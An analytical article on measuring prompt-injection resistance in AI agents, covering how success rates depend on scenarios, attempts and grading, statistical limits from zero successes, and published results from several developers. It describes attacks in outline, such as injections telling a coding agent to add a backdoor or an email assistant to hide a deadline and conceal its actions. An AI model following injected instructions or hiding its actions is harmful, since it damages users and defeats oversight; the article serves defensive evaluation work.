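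## What would show that fewer injections succeed?

A company could use its old logs to find out how often criminals try a weakness after it has been repaired. To show that injections succeed less often, the company also has to measure a success rate, and a single success rate is weak evidence of a decline.

In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in between 66% and 99.1% of scenarios, depending on the attacker and the number of queries, so Google could truthfully advertise either number.

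### What goes into a success rate

The choice of scenarios can affect the measured success rate as much as the attacker does. For the 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. For example, an injection might tell a coding agent to add a backdoor while fixing a bug. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions that had nothing to do with the user's task. An unrelated action is easier for a model to recognise as out of place, but a harmful one gives it an extra reason to refuse, so nobody can convert one test's success rate into the other's.

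Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Kurakin and colleagues counted an injection as a failure if even one number the agent recorded differed from what the attacker wanted. That is reasonable for a test of how precisely an attacker can control an agent. But by the same standard, an attack that aimed to steal 500 dollars and took 400 would count as a failure, even though the victim lost 400 dollars.

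Safeguards also change the result. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the success rate of injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension from 8.0% to 1.4%. Readers may not be able to tell from a model's name which safeguards were on. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

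The success rate also depends on what the successes are divided by. Participants in the contest made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 of them for judging. Of those, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The lower figure counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, although no judge looked at it. Counting scenarios instead of attempts changes the rate much more. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

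One remedy is to change a single condition at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws this approach from a study of 14 models. Another is to publish injection success rates at several query budgets, because a single rate does not show how success rises with more attempts.

### Easy and hard scenarios

Narisetty and colleagues cite figures of this kind that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 in 2025. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Anthropic has released several models since, so these figures don't describe its current products, but they make a good worked example.

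If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would do considerably better:

$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The likeliest reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose scenario $i$ breaks with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. The expected share of $n$ scenarios broken within $k$ attempts is then

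$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

Easy scenarios break early, and breaking them again does not raise $S_k$. Harder ones take more attempts to break or never break. So unless all scenarios are equally hard to break, $S_k$ for more than one attempt is lower than it would be if each broke at the average rate.

Anthropic's three figures can't show how hard the hardest scenarios are to break. The figures fit well if 63% of scenarios break with probability 7.5% on each attempt and the rest never break. They also fit well if 61% break with probability 7.7% and the rest break once in 2,000 attempts.

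| Attempts | Anthropic's figures (%) | All scenarios equally hard (%) | 37% never break (%) | 39% break once in 2,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99 | 63 | 63 |
| 1,000 | – | over 99 | 63 | 76 |
| 10,000 | – | over 99 | 63 | over 99 |

The last two columns are the same up to a hundred attempts, then differ. In one, more than a third of the scenarios stay safe from this attacker however many times it tries, while in the other they only take more attempts to break. A developer that wants to show which column describes its product must either test with many more attempts or find a reason why the remaining scenarios can't be broken.

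The unevenness may also come from the attacker. An attacker that uses ninety of its hundred attempts to reword one bad idea has tried few different attacks, and a more inventive one might break the scenarios it couldn't. Running several separate searches on each scenario would help tell whether this is happening. If they all fail on the same scenarios, those scenarios are probably hard, at least for that kind of attacker.

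If the chance of breaking each scenario stays the same on every attempt, new successes should become rarer as the attempts go on. An attacker that learns can reverse this trend. When Argon attacked itself, it broke more scenarios in its last 170 queries than in its first 150. The increase may be luck, but it is a reason not to extend a curve beyond the number of queries tested.

Persistence can also help jailbreaks succeed. VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at first and in 78.5% when it spread the attack over several turns.

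### What zero successes prove

If the true success rate is $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible, in the usual sense of 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No injection succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, which puts the success rate below about 2.3%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for the 720 attempts that Trajectory Labs made with Anthropic's automatic reviewer on, and about 0.02% for the output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

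These limits hold only for attacks drawn the same way as the test attacks. All 15,000 attacks on the output filter came from one kind of search, so the result gives no upper limit on how often an attacker could get the chatbot to spell out a secret letter by letter.

The attempts weren't independent either, because they came in searches of 5,000 in which new messages built on earlier ones. If each search counts as one test, the 15,000 attacks are only three tests, and three tests without a leak are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%. The right upper limit probably lies between 0.02% and 63%, a range too wide to be much help in deciding whether to rely on the filter.

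Such a limit can also fail to hold for a different attacker. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke Argon in none of 100 scenarios, which puts that attacker's success rate below about 3%. Argon, attacking itself with the same budget, succeeded in 13.

When very few injections succeed, grading mistakes can outnumber real successes. Suppose the true success rate is 0.02% and the grader wrongly records one in every thousand failed attempts as a success. The measured rate will be about 0.12%, six times the true rate. A grader that misses real successes makes the measured rate too low, and it can even be zero when some injections succeeded. *Gray Swan*, a page of notes on the testing firm, describes how the firm and Anthropic found grading problems in one of its benchmarks and corrected them before publishing results for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers who report rates close to zero should have people read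 all the recorded successes and a sample of the recorded failures.

A very low success rate can also leave many victims. OpenAI reported that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. If indirect injections in real use succeeded at the same rate, a million malicious emails and web pages would produce 500 successes. If a better model then cut the rate to 0.02% but attackers made ten times as many attempts, successes would rise to 2,000 even though the model was more than twice as resistant.

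### Before and after a repair

To show that a repair works, a developer should attack the agent before and after it, using the same attacker, scenarios and query budget, and change nothing else. Anthropic came close to this when it tested its browser extension with the old safeguards and then the improved ones. The developer should also have the attacker create new attacks against the repaired agent, because stored attacks alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust than it was.

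Small improvements are hard to detect. If the injection success rate falls from 2% to 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts against each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the fall from luck. Repeated attempts on a few scenarios aren't independent enough, because they mostly show how the agent handles those scenarios. The benchmark with the grading problems, for example, has 19 scenarios.

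The number of attempts an attacker gets also has to match, and it often doesn't. Anthropic's figures cover up to 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 and up to 15 against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general test, while Gray Swan's coding attacker had up to 200 against Mythos Preview. Kurakin and colleagues make comparison easier by measuring the share of scenarios that resist the first $k$ adaptive attempts. Publishing this share for many values of $k$ lets readers choose the number of attempts that interests them.

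An attacker that once broke most models eventually breaks none, and testers can then no longer use it to tell good defences from better ones. But if they replace it, the new results can't be compared with the old. Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem by running every attacker against every defender. With Argon as the attacker, resistance rose steeply from the weakest Gemini model to the strongest, which is good evidence of progress against a fixed attacker.

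Outsiders can seldom repeat such tests, because most research groups keep their attackers private so that criminals can't use them. The only open-source adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce was Prompt Siren, from Facebook's researchers. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in two of 80 scenarios, while their own attacker broke six with a modest budget. So outsiders can check only weak attackers, because the strong ones belong to companies testing their own products. An independent firm can partly solve this by keeping its attacker private and running it for several developers, as Gray Swan does with a tool called Shade.

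### Outside attackers and useful agents

Outside testers also help because they may notice weaknesses the developer misses. A persuasive result would need tests by both people, who may think of new classes of attack, and automated attackers, which can easily repeat a test whenever the agent changes.

The security firm PromptArmor built an automated test that covers long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims to be the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon, another of Google's Gemini 4 models. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it gains from high success rates, just as developers gain from low ones. But if the attacks on Carbon are sound, they show that a model with a clean result on other benchmarks can still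 be vulnerable.

A repaired agent also has to remain useful. Progent reduced attack success, but the agent completed fewer tasks with it, so the reduction alone would make Progent look better than it is.

The tests by Kurakin and colleagues count an agent as having resisted an injection if it calls no tool after reading it, whether it gives the user a good answer or simply stops. They check that the agent works properly only up to that point, by requiring its earlier steps to match a correct sequence. A better score would count the scenarios in which the agent ignores the injection and also finishes the task. Developers should also report how well the agent performs without any attack, since most of what agents read is harmless.

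### Attacks that the user never sees

Even a perfect set of tests would not show how often injections succeed in real use. Counting user complaints could miss some successful injections, because users may not notice anything wrong.

Dziemian and colleagues made concealment part of their contest for this reason. If an injection gets an email assistant to hide a deadline, for example, the user sees only a harmless summary. Many products keep a record of the agent's actions, but the researchers think these records are too long and complicated for people to check properly. A hijacked agent may also make up a plausible explanation for what it did.

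None of the eight earlier benchmarks they compared required concealment. In their own benchmark, a model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, and in most scenarios an attack succeeded only if every score was above 7. They chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on this one, so a different threshold could have given a somewhat different success rate.

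An attack success rate can mislead if it counts only attacks in which the agent both takes the harmful action and hides it from the user. Suppose a repair makes an agent tell the user about suspicious instructions but doesn't stop it from following them. The success rate would fall, although the agent would take the harmful action just as often. The warning would still help, because the user could cancel a payment or correct a calendar. But developers should publish two figures, one for how often the agent takes the harmful action and one for how often it also hides it.

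In real use, concealment is only one of several things that change at once. The number of reported injections is

$$R = N\,m\,p\,d$$

where $N$ is the number of items that agents read, $m$ is the share that are malicious, $p$ is the share of malicious items that succeed and $d$ is the share of successes that somebody notices and reports. Only $p$ measures how well agents resist. The following figures are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.

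| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Items that agents read | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Malicious items | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Successful injections | 500 | 1,000 |
| Reported injections | 100 | 80 |

Only the success rate per malicious item bears on whether repair is working. It fell from 5% to 2.5%, so the agents became twice as resistant. Over the same period, reports fell by a fifth and successful injections doubled, which a company could present as progress and a critic as failure, respectively.

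Measuring $p$ directly means finding the malicious items, including the ones nobody noticed. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one web page in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of injections succeed, a company would need to find about 300 malicious items and confirm that none succeeded. If its agents visited pages at random, it would have to check about 30 million pages.

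A company could avoid most of that work by using a detector to pick out suspicious items, but this would bias the result. The injections a detector misses are quite likely to be the ones agents also miss, especially if the company trained both on the same attacks. It would be safer to use the detector for most of the search and have people check a random sample of what it passed as harmless. The company could also work backwards from agents' actions, for example by examining emails they sent to addresses the user had never mentioned. All of these methods require reading customers' private data, which is a good reason for companies to be cautious.

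A halfway method is to collect injections from the web and run them against agents in controlled trials. When Khodayari and colleagues did this, models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. The attacks were real, so the result doesn't depend on a researcher's guess about what criminals write. But it covers only public web pages, not private email, and the collection will miss the best-hidden attacks.

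### What developers and governments have published

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that model's system card has a separate section on prompt injection. Results for the two companies' slightly older models can't establish how well the new ones resist injections, but they show what kind of evidence each company offers.

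OpenAI regularly reports on injections, including in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from September and its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. This means 2.87% of indirect injections succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. That would be an improvement of about a quarter if OpenAI used the same attacker, scenarios and budget both times. The direct figure would mislead someone choosing an email agent, since indirect injections succeeded almost 300 times as often.

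Anthropic's results cover more of what a buyer would want to know. In the general test, run by an outside firm, Gray Swan, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports gains over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks. On these results, Opus 5 is both harder to inject and more useful, but Anthropic changed too much between the two models for anyone to credit a particular repair.

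However, Anthropic's models don't improve evenly across tests. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. On coding and computer-use safety tests, the same model scored between two earlier ones, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Publishing only the Gray Swan result would have given the impression that the new model was the best on every test.

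Google deserves credit for publishing the most demanding test of its own newest models, since the result looks much worse than the one it reported a month earlier. In its October safety report, as cited by Kurakin and colleagues, Google reported that attacks carried over from the 2025 contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In November, its researchers reported breaking Argon in about a third of scenarios when it ran without its outside safeguards.

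The table sets the evidence that would count against some of the closest published examples.

| Evidence | Close published example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacker and budget before and after a repair | Anthropic's browser extension with old and new safeguards | The attacker used known techniques |
| Attacker run afresh against the newer agent | Four Gemini models, tested by Kurakin and colleagues | The models differ in more than their repairs |
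| Outside attackers, human and automated | The 2025 contest, Gray Swan's tests and PromptArmor's benchmark | No common attacker, scenarios or budget |
| Unchanged performance on ordinary tasks | Task scores before and after training, from He and colleagues | Small open models |
| Successes per malicious item in real use | Real web injections in trials by Khodayari and colleagues | Controlled trials without real users |

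The first four kinds of evidence therefore exist, but they come from different products and research groups. A developer could produce all four for one agent using public methods. The fifth is the hardest to get, and the nearest example is still a laboratory test.

Government institutes have mostly contributed outside testing. CAISI, the American institute, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them easier to trick than leading American models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. It also helped analyse the 2025 contest and plans to use the data to improve its measurements.

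Dziemian and colleagues gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute all the attacks from the contest, while each partner company received only those on its own models and on open ones. The institutes could therefore test a Google model with attacks that had succeeded against Anthropic's models and that Google had no chance to train on. Attacks from 2025 are now too weak to distinguish the best models, so the institutes would need new ones, from later rounds of the contest or from their own automated attackers.
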